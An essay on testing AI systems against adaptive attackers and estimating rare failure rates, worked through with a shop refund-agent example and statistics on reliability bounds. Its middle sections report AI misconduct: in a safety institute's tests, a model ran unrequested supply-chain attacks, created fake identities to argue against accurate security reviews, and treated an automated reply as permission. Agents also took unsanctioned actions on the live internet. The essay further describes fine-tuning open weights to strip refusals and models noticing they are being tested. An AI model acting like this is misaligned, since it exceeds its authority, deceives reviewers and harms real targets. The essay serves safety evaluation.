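It is reasonable to let the test attacker read the defence's specification, because real attackers can often work out a good deal by probing, and secrets leak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), on attacks against image classifiers, defines an *adaptive attack* as one that its designer constructs after the defence is completely specified, using any knowledge of the defence that the threat model allows. If engineers then modify the defence, an adaptive attack has to take account of the new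 version. A developer that replaces its safeguard classifier therefore needs a new attack as well as a rerun of the old ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier testing and then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

Tests with a fixed list of attacks need fewer resources, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's model, describes them as a useful baseline. They are much less informative about attackers who respond to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences, which their developers had typically tested on fixed or weak attacks. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a detector that scores 10%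 better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

A defence that some attacks get past can still be worth having if it makes them take more queries or money, so an assessor should report both amounts as well as how often attacks succeed. In *SecPO* (2026), a new way of training a model to resist hidden instructions raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 109 to 227 and the average cost from $5.92 to $34.90. Both averages cover only successful attacks, so they leave out what an attacker spends on failures. A cost of $35 wouldn't deter someone hoping for a £60 refund, but having to make 227 queries might if the shop closes each account after five refusals.

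When the attacker is an AI agent, the limit on time and attempts becomes a limit on computing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2026 that raising the usual computing caps changes how capable agents appear. AISI also says in its website summary that raising the caps changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving. Omitting the cap from a test report makes the results about as hard to interpret as omitting the number of attempts.

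### Conversations instead of single prompts

Many safety tests consist of one prompt and one reply, so they don't cover attackers who adapt during a conversation. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse at first and then provide the same information after several follow-up questions. In the paper's example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question looks harmless by itself.

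Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and react to what the tested model says, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails a conversation if any of its responses is inappropriate. This way of counting is sensible, but it makes the failure rate depend on conversation length. If a model failed independently on 1% of its replies, it would fail 1% of conversations with one reply and about 18% of conversations with twenty. Failure rates per conversation are therefore comparable only when the conversations are about equally long.

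Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker reads each of the defender's replies and changes its approach. When they counted only the first turn, the attacker succeeded 0 to 1% of the time, so a developer who tested only that turn would have found almost nothing wrong. The defenders keep no memory between rounds, which probably makes them easier to attack than an agent that remembers earlier attempts.

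The paper also criticises relying on refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well but may still fail a person who needs sympathy and directions to help. Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals too. It also warns that AI judges can overlook harmful content or favour longer answers, and it wants psychologists, biologists and other experts to define a good answer.

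That last point is easier for the shop. It can give a simulated customer facts that the agent can't see, such as that the parcel did arrive, and have the two exchange up to 40 messages. The shop then checks the payment record instead of asking another model whether the agent behaved well. If it runs honest customers through the same procedure, it will also learn how many legitimate refunds the agent refuses.

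### Removing the safeguards on purpose

Some assessors go further and remove the safeguards. They did this in one well-documented test because attackers would be able to do the same, and in another to see what the model would do without safeguards.

The first concerned gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, and the developer can't withdraw it or put a filter in front of it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore attacked the model before its release, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch.

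OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss in two ways. The first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and left its general abilities intact. The second tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, with 264 practice challenges. An ordinary safety evaluation would have missed some of the resulting capability. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, but after the training it exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%.

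For the release, the important comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its "High" level, meaning that o3 didn't significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It also scored lower on the cybersecurity challenges, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Training had little effect on the cybersecurity results, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker looking for flaws in downloaded code might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

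This was a serious attempt to find the worst case within a declared set, although the developer had an interest in the result and used it in deciding to release the model. Wallace and colleagues say that small training sets and simple tools may have left some capability undiscovered. They also did not retrain the competing open models, and so underestimated how dangerous those could become. No amount of effort in 2025 could have solved a further problem, which is that the weights remain available while training methods improve, so attackers will be able to do more with the same budget in later years.

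In the second test, published in September 2026, AISI examined whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its task. AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which block hacking. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model received a security-testing task in a sandbox without internet access, along with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, in which malicious code enters software that other people install, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Among other things, Astra created fake identities and used them to argue against accurate security reviews.

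AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply is therefore one of the test's conditions, and a plain "no" might have led to fewer completed attacks.

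The 29.2% describes a model in one scenario and can't be read as a failure rate for the product. To estimate how often the deployed system would complete such an attack in the same scenario, one would need

share of runs with an attack × share of those attacks that the safeguards miss.

The product would be about 0.3% if the safeguards missed 1 attack in 100, and about 6% if they missed 1 in 5. AISI's test supplies only the first factor. Multiplying the two is also a simplification, because a blocked model may try another route. Neither figure is the share of all requests that would lead to an attack, because ordinary customers seldom give the model a task like this one.

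The test still shows an operator how much the safeguards have to catch, and what could happen if someone disabled or evaded them. It also lets the operator compare models whose differences a strong classifier would hide. The result doesn't depend on the classifier, so it remains informative if OpenAI replaces the classifier, but not if OpenAI replaces the model.

OpenAI's own test, which ranked the two models the other way round, gave them difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests use different scenarios and count different things, but a buyer who had read only one would choose the model that did worse in the other. AISI's result shows that Astra's 0% doesn't extend to every task in which a model could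 exceed its authority.

Removing the safeguards doesn't make a test severe in every respect. AISI's later test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted weakness, was harsher than real use in some ways and milder in others. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. The classifiers were off again. But the network had no security team watching it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models start closer to their target than AISI had intended. The result could also understate what the models can do, since they might do better with better scaffolding,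 a larger budget or human help. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the danger to a real company.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

The more contrived a test is, the more clues a model that behaves safely only when tested has to recognise it. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September result, and OpenAI's safety report on Astra lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests. In another AISI experiment in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it and inferred a human operator's identity, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

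The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A model that believes nothing is real may do things it would avoid on a live system, much as a player robs a bank in a video game. On that view, Astra's 29.2% is too high.

The best reply comes from an accident during a cyber test in July 2026. AISI had given agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. The prompt named the networks they were allowed to attack but, according to OpenAI, gave no explicit rules for using the internet. In 122 attempts, AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). The agents targeted real people and organisations, but as far as AISI knows, they did not succeed.

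AISI could not say how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario. Its answer, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, was that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". This answer seems right when a test finds a failure. If the agents knew the targets were real, the objection that they thought the scenario was fictional doesn't apply. If they mistook real targets for simulated ones, then even a model that behaves badly only in simulations is dangerous, because it can't reliably tell when it is in one.

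The reply doesn't apply when the model passes a test, so the assessor then has to reduce the clues and measure whether they affect the model's behaviour. The shop could use realistic names and order histories, the same payment interface as the live service, and replayed customer traffic where privacy rules allow. It could also run the same 5,000 deceptive requests twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as customers called "Test User 7", and once without them. If the agent made 5 unauthorised refunds in the first batch and 40 in the second, the shop would know that its older, cruder tests had made the agent look safer than it was. Equal numbers would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the agent might have recognised both batches as tests.

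## What a finite test shows about rare failures

Suppose the shop sends its refund agent 2,995 test requests and the agent makes no unauthorised refund. This shows that the failure rate is unlikely to be above 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. At 1 in 1,000, the agent would still make about ten unauthorised refunds a day, the most the requirement permits.

### The bound from a clean test

If the agent fails on each request independently with probability p, the chance that it handles n requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is high, a clean test would take a lot of luck. The *upper bound* at confidence c is the failure rate at which the chance of a clean test has fallen to 1 − c. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c and solving for p gives

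upper bound = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

| Clean trials | Upper bound at 95% | Unauthorised refunds a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| 299 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 | 10 |
| about 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests. Srivastava proposes that the shop set its tolerable failure rate before testing and accept the claim only if the upper bound is no higher than that rate.

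The 95% describes the test procedure, meaning that if the agent's true rate were 1 in 1,000 or more, at most 5% of such tests would come out clean. How confident the shop should be about this particular agent also depends on what it had reason to believe beforehand. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the assessor states a partial belief, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions that fit it. Suppose the shop is 50% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic assumption is that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if the shop is right and just over 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. The chance of a clean test is 74% in the first case and 5% in the second, so after a clean test the shop can be at least 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.025) ≈ 94% sure that the agent meets the requirement. If the shop had been only 10% sure before the test,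 the figure would be 62%.

Requiring a test with no failures also rejects many acceptable systems. The agent described earlier, with a true rate of 0.6 per 1,000, has only a 17% chance of handling 2,995 requests without a failure. The shop could decide in advance to allow one failure, which raises the number of trials to about 4,740. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system that probably fails at half the permitted rate, and uses a standard approximation to find how many random tests would support the claim. For the shop, that is roughly 7,700 tests, though the approximation is crude when the expected number of failures is only about four.

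The shop can't keep running the same agent through fresh batches until one is clean, because an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 23% chance of at least one clean batch in five.

### What the bound takes for granted

Engineers have used the formula for safety systems for decades. The protection system that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the assumptions that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, attaches to such a claim. The important ones are that the tests follow the same distribution as demands in use, that test runs are independent, and that the tester can detect every failure.

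These conditions are easier to satisfy in a reactor than in a shop. Operators reset a protection system after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state, and the right response to a simulated emergency is nearly always to shut the reactor down. The shop can check for most failures in the payment record, but someone still has to decide whether the policy allowed each refund. If the checker misses half the unauthorised refunds, a test of 2,995 requests that finds none supports an upper bound on their rate no tighter than about 0.002.

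Independence is harder to ensure. If the shop runs all 2,995 tests on one afternoon when the retriever happens to be working, it has observed the retriever's condition only once. Rewording a few requests many times causes a similar problem. At the extreme, if all versions of a request pass or fail together, 2,995 requests made from 100 originals count as only 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assessors don't have to assume independence. They can state how confident they are that results are positively or negatively correlated, and again work from the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence. The shop would still need some evidence about the correlation, and it would get more by spreading the tests over several weeks.

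### Failures that appear only at scale

A failure with probability 1 in 100,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 trials. The shop's agent handles a million requests in 100 days, and over that many requests the failure is almost certain to occur, about ten times on average.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in language models. The researchers asked five models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it replied once to each, using the setting that always picks the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one safe reply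 is only weak evidence that the next reply to the same question will be safe.

Most companies can't run 300,000 tests of a complete agent after every change, and showing that a failure rate is below 1 in a billion would take three billion. They can instead extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a smaller test, or test more heavily where failures are common and correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

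### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from test queries to deployment. They estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For a query that got a safe reply, this probability might be 1 in 50 or 1 in 50 million. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include riskier queries than any in the test.

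The forecast takes four steps:

1. Draw a set of test queries, for example 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Keep the ten highest. Among 1,000 queries, the highest represents roughly the riskiest 1 in 1,000 and the tenth the riskiest 1 in 100.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky.
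4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. The score there gives the probability for the riskiest query that the deployment is likely to include.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. If the line holds, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor, which is one half in this invented example.

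| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻² |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹ |

A developer who tested only 1,000 queries and took one reply to each would probably see nothing wrong. But 100,000 queries are forecast to include one that produces the behaviour in one of every ten replies.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual values. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. 72% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were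 within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but a developer has no way to tell in advance whether its own forecast is one of those that are badly wrong.

A forecast that is too low makes a system seem safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

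Most of these checks measured the probability that the model produces one particular sentence, a stand-in for harm that is quick to calculate. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled actual replies and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would succeed in more than half of attempts. These results are encouraging, but the experiment involved 10,000 queries, a tiny fraction of what a popular model receives.

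The forecast also requires deployment queries to come from the same distribution as the test queries. If the shop drew its test requests from last month's traffic, it would be forecasting for customers like last month's. Jones and colleagues tested attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real ones may. The line depends on only ten points, so an unlucky test set can change its slope, and the published forecasts have no error bars. The shop would also care more about the average risk across all requests than about the single riskiest one. Jones and colleagues also forecast a version of this, the chance of at least one failure when every query gets one reply. That chance can be high even when no individual query is very risky.

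### Testing where failures are common

When testers know roughly where the failures are, they can use *importance sampling*. They test that region far more often than customers reach it, then give each result a weight to correct for this. If condition x occurs with probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, then

estimated failure rate = average over tests of [1 if the test failed, otherwise 0] × p(x)/q(x).

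The conditions for the stale-policy failure described earlier occur in 0.0005 of requests. Suppose the agent pays wrongly on 20% of those requests and never on others, so its true failure rate is 0.0001. A test of 2,000 ordinary requests would include about one with these conditions and would probably show no failures.

Now suppose half of the shop's 2,000 test requests are of this kind. Each of these has a weight of 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001, and each of the others has a weight of 0.9995/0.5 = 1.999. About 200 requests fail, all of the first kind, so the estimate is 200 × 0.001 / 2,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. Ordinary sampling would take about 2.5 million requests to be as precise.

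The estimate can be wrong if the agent has a second kind of failure that nobody knows about. If the agent also fails on 1 in 5,000 of the other requests, its true rate is 0.0003. There is an 82% chance that none of the 1,000 tests of those requests fails, and the shop would then report a third of the true rate. If one of them does fail, its large weight raises the estimate elevenfold, to 0.0011. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and treat it as a central difficulty of the method.

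For a language model, the region that matters is usually a set of possible replies that nobody can list, so Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To make this version, they find the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add that difference to its activations as it writes. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The unsafe model must be able to produce every reply that the original can, so they may mix the two models or let the original take over after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

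They also found that the estimated rate of harmful answers can differ greatly between wordings of the same question. Asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million replies. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 19%.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. Their method adjusts the model's weights to make the event more common, and doesn't need an example of the event to start from. They tested it on two small models and more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, and checked the estimates against independently calculated probabilities. For the rarest events in one group, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. Even so, with 128 samples per estimate, 5% of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically wrong by more than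 a factor of about 16.

Another option is to measure a less safe model and extrapolate back. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B with a version that had lost its tendency to refuse. They measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests and extended the trend to the original model. This took up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and it beat importance sampling. However, the comparison measured how well the methods distinguished prompts that occasionally succeed from prompts that never did in 100,000 attempts, which is easier than estimating the rate accurately. A commenter pointed out that the two models might fail in different ways. If the unsafe version always insults people with one word and the original prefers another, the trend for the first word can't be used to predict how often the original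 uses the second.

All three methods require access to the model's internals or word probabilities, which a shop that rents its model may not have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only prompts, replies and a way to grade how bad each reply is. Its method keeps the fraction of prompts in a batch that drew the worst replies, generates variations on them, and repeats the process with the new batch. If it keeps the worst 10% twice and 30% of the replies in the last batch are then worse than a set limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the paper presents its results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often customers will see the behaviour.

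The experiments behind these methods mostly test models on single prompts. The shop could apply the same mathematics to a whole agent, but it would have to know how often each condition occurs in use.

### When the mix of requests changes

Every bound so far depends on the operational profile. Suppose the shop has upper bounds of 0.001 on ordinary requests and 0.01 on difficult ones, and that they are jointly valid, meaning that the two hold together with 95% confidence. One way to get them is to bound each rate at 97.5%, which takes 3,688 clean tests of ordinary requests and 368 of difficult ones. With 95% ordinary requests, the overall bound is

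0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145.

If the mix changes to half and half, it becomes

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0055,

or 55 unauthorised refunds a day instead of 14.5.

Adding the bounds in this way is safe but wasteful, because it assumes that both failure rates are as high as they could be. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound that treats the tests together. At 95% confidence, clean results are compatible with any failure rates qᵢ for which the sum of nᵢ × qᵢ is at most ln(1/0.05), or about 3, where nᵢ is the number of tests in class i. The most pessimistic possibility is that all the undetected failures lie in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share pᵢ of use. That gives

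upper bound = (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/(1 − c)).

With the shop's 4,056 clean tests, this bound is 0.00077 for the original 95-to-5 mix and 0.0041 for an even mix. The tests therefore meet the requirement of 0.001 as long as the mix stays at 95 to 5, although they failed to meet it when the shop added the bounds. To meet it for an even mix as well, the shop would need 1,130 more clean tests of difficult requests and no more of ordinary ones.

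Misjudging how often a class of inputs occurs matters most for rare classes, because they get few tests. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread across five classes, which gives an upper bound of 0.001 on its failure probability. One class gets only six of those tests because it is expected to make up 0.2% of use. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.040. With 300 more tests in that class, the bound would have risen only to 0.0022, and with 300 more in every class it would have stayed at 0.001.

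A class with no tests is worse still, because the system could fail on every request in that class and the results would be the same. In the earlier example, retriever outages affect 0.2% of the shop's requests. If the test included no outages, they alone could add 0.002 to the failure rate, twice the total the shop allows.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests another use for old tests, reweighting each class's results by how often the class is expected in use. This helps when a company has thousands of tests that it didn't choose to match how its customers use the system. But reweighting can't supply results for a class that nobody tested, and it corrects only for changes in how often each class occurs. If the difficult requests become more devious, the old tests of that class no longer represent it.

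An adversary who controls the mix of requests could draw them all from the weakest class, so the shop would need about 3,000 tests without a failure in each class. Even those tests would cover only the tactics that its testers used.

### Failures found by deliberate search

The share of attempts that succeed in a deliberate search for failures, such as the 18% of simulated encounters in the ACAS X study, is not the failure rate in use. Importance sampling also favours bad cases, but the tester can correct for this by weighting each case by p(x)/q(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. In an ordinary red-team exercise, where people or programs try to make the system fail, attackers choose each message based on the last reply, so nobody knows this ratio and the count can't be corrected.

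A worst-case search can make failures look more or less common than they are in use. Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss common ones because it searched the wrong kind of input. If testers discover a 900-character message that makes the refund agent pay 30% of the time, there is practically no chance that a customer would write it by accident. If they find no failures in two weeks, they still can't apply a zero-failure bound, because they didn't draw their messages from the profile of use.

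Results from forced tests are still useful, but they apply only to the forced condition. In Srivastava's invented example, all 60 forced refund attempts were blocked, which gives an upper bound of 0.060 on the failure rate *per forced attempt*. (This comes from a two-sided 95% interval; the formula above gives 0.049.) To get a rate per request, the shop has to multiply this bound by how often such attempts occur. If 1 request in 2,000 leads to one, the bound is 0.00003, or at most about one completed refund every three days. If fraudsters raise that to 1 request in 10, the bound is 0.006, or at most 60 a day. The frequency of the 900-character message could likewise go from almost nothing to hundreds a day if somebody posts it on a forum.

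## When a qualification carries over to a changed system

Suppose the refund agent has passed its qualification, and a supplier then offers the shop a better safeguard classifier. Repeating the whole qualification would be expensive, so the shop would prefer to test the new classifier alone and rely on the old results for everything else. Its argument might go like this:

1. The old configured system met the requirement.
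2. The new component does at least as well as the old one on the component's own test.
3. Nothing else in the system has changed.
4. Every other part still receives the kind of input on which the shop tested it.
5. The old tests exercised the component's role in the system.
6. The operating conditions are the same.
7. Therefore, the new configured system meets the requirement too.

Some regulators accept arguments of this general kind. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give two examples: the US simplifies approval for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and a French railway rule requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before. Technical standards can be stricter. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in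 Safety*, IEC 61508 accepts a record of successful use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They have some sympathy with the complaint that this is too strict, since a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does.

The first premise depends on how strong the original test was. With 95% ordinary requests, the shop's 4,056 clean tests gave an upper bound of 0.00077 on the failure rate, against a limit of 0.001. That leaves room for about two more unauthorised refunds a day. If the new classifier might add three, the old result no longer supports the claim, even if every other premise is true. The shop also needs to have kept the test requests and a record of the full configuration to work out what the old system passed.

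### A better component in a worse system

A component's score on its own test can improve while the system gets worse. Suppose the old classifier misses 10% of attacks, the language model complies with 20% of them, and these failures are independent. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both, so 2% succeed. The new classifier misses only 5% of attacks, but the model complies with every one of those, so 5% succeed.

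| Out of 1,000 attacks | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses | 100 | 50 |
| Model complies with, among those missed | 20 | 50 |
| Success rate | 2% | 5% |

The new classifier makes half as many errors, and fraudsters succeed two and a half times as often.

The language model is unchanged and would still comply with 200 of the 1,000 attacks if it received them all. But it now receives a different selection of attacks and complies with all of them, up from one in five. The replacement has therefore also made the premise about inputs false, even though the model could have received each of these messages before.

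The example is extreme, but some overlap between the failures seems likely. A polite and detailed lie about a lost parcel may be hard for both a classifier and a language model. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini consider it unrealistic to assume that redundant channels fail independently, even when engineers have designed them to differ.

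Without independence, tests of the separate components give only a range. If the classifier misses a share a of attacks and the model complies with a share b, the *Fréchet bounds* are

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share of attacks that succeed ≤ min(a, b).

The upper bound holds because the attacks that get past both layers can't outnumber those that get past the stricter one. The lower bound is above zero only if a and b add up to more than 1, because only then must the two groups of attacks overlap. The range is 0 to 10% for the old classifier and 0 to 5% for the new one. To guarantee from component tests alone that at most 2% of attacks succeed, the shop would need a classifier that misses at most 2%.

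A third layer may add less protection than it appears to. If a check on the payment server misses 5% of wrongful refunds and all three layers fail independently, 1 attack in 2,000 succeeds. Without assuming independence, the guaranteed upper bound is still 5%, or 1 in 20.

A small joint test can resolve most of this uncertainty. The shop sends attacks to the new classifier and gives only the ones it misses to the language model. For the success rate to stay at 2% or below, the model may comply with at most 40% of these missed attacks, since 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. If the model resists six out of six, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit, because 0.6⁶ is less than 0.05. Collecting six missed attacks takes about 120 attempts. In the counterexample, the model would comply with the first missed attack. The calculation assumes that the 5% miss rate is accurate and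 that the test attacks resemble real ones, so it doesn't cover a fraudster who searches for messages that defeat both layers.

The component's own test may also measure the wrong thing. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a new component can meet its written specification more reliably than the old one and still make the system less reliable, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs. For example, the old classifier might have blocked most very long messages, which confuse the language model. If the specification didn't require this, a new classifier could meet it perfectly and let them all through. The shop could look for such cases by giving the new classifier every message the old one blocked and examining the ones it lets through.

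### What else changes with the component

Replacing one file can change the effect of settings that stayed the same. Suppose the system blocks any message that the classifier scores above 0.8. The new classifier also returns scores from 0 to 1, but it gives typical attacks only 0.7. The threshold in the settings file is still 0.8, so the system now blocks almost nothing.

Retraining a model can have wider effects. Engineers at Google coined the slogan "changing anything changes everything" for machine-learning systems, in which the model learns from all its inputs jointly. Suppose the shop has a small model that predicts fraud from a customer's account age and number of earlier refunds. Staff correct some errors in the account ages and retrain the model. Account age is now a more reliable clue, so the model gives it more weight and earlier refunds less. A customer with an old account and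 a dozen suspicious refunds may now pass, although nobody changed the data on refunds. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, likewise warn that developers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the training data will affect a model.

The slogan is an exaggeration when applied to a whole configured system. A new classifier doesn't change the language model's weights, and it can affect the model only through the messages it lets through. It also doesn't change a payment cap that ordinary code enforces. The shop can therefore trace many effects of replacing a component, but it can't trace the effects of retraining inside a model.

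Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI products often depend on models that other companies maintain and may update without notice. The owner then can't freeze the configuration that passed the tests. To support the claim that nothing else has changed, the shop needs fixed version numbers for every component, including hosted ones, and a comparison of all settings before and after the replacement. If the supplier won't commit to a fixed version, the shop can't support that claim.

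Inputs to the unchanged parts need a separate check. A new retriever might find the right policy more often than the old one but return eight passages instead of three, some of them out of date. The shop could log what the language model receives under each retriever and compare the length of the text, the number of passages and their dates. That would catch this change, but Picardi and colleagues caution that shifts in complex inputs such as images are difficult to detect, and free text is probably no easier. In the counterexample with the two classifiers, for example, the messages that reach the model under the new classifier might look ordinary by every measure the shop logged.

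### Tested parts and an untested whole

The old tests are relevant to a new component only if they tested the job it has to do. If the shop's 4,056 requests included no attacks, the agent could have passed with its classifier switched off, and passing would be no reason to trust either classifier. The shop can check this by switching the classifier off and rerunning the tests. If the agent still passes, the tests can't support a claim about the classifier.

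Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, examined when a program has been tested enough. She uses the term *adequacy criterion* for a rule for deciding when testers may stop. Branch adequacy, for example, requires that the tests together follow every branch of the program's flowchart. A program can pass every test and still be inadequately tested if there were too few tests.

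Her axioms are conditions that any sensible criterion should meet, and two of them concern programs made of parts. According to *antidecomposition*, tests can be adequate for a whole program but not for one of its components. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland illustrate this with a program that reads two numbers and sorts them with a general sorting routine. No test of the program can give the routine more than two numbers to sort. The shop would face this problem if it took a classifier that had worked well in another company's product, where customers could write only short messages.

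The converse, *anticomposition*, is the axiom that matters most for carrying over a qualification. Tests can be adequate for one component, and the values it passes on can be adequate for testing a second, yet the same tests can be inadequate for the two combined. Memon explains that this rules out criteria that don't provide for testing how the components interact. If each of two components has two branches, two tests can cover all four branches but only two of the four combinations.

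These axioms state only that such programs exist, not that every assembly of tested parts has the problem. Kaiser and Perry (1988), in *INFUSE Test Management*, went further when they applied the axioms to object-oriented programming, in which programmers build software from reusable units called classes. They concluded that, in general, testers must retest a class in every context where it is reused, although they had expected reuse to reduce testing.

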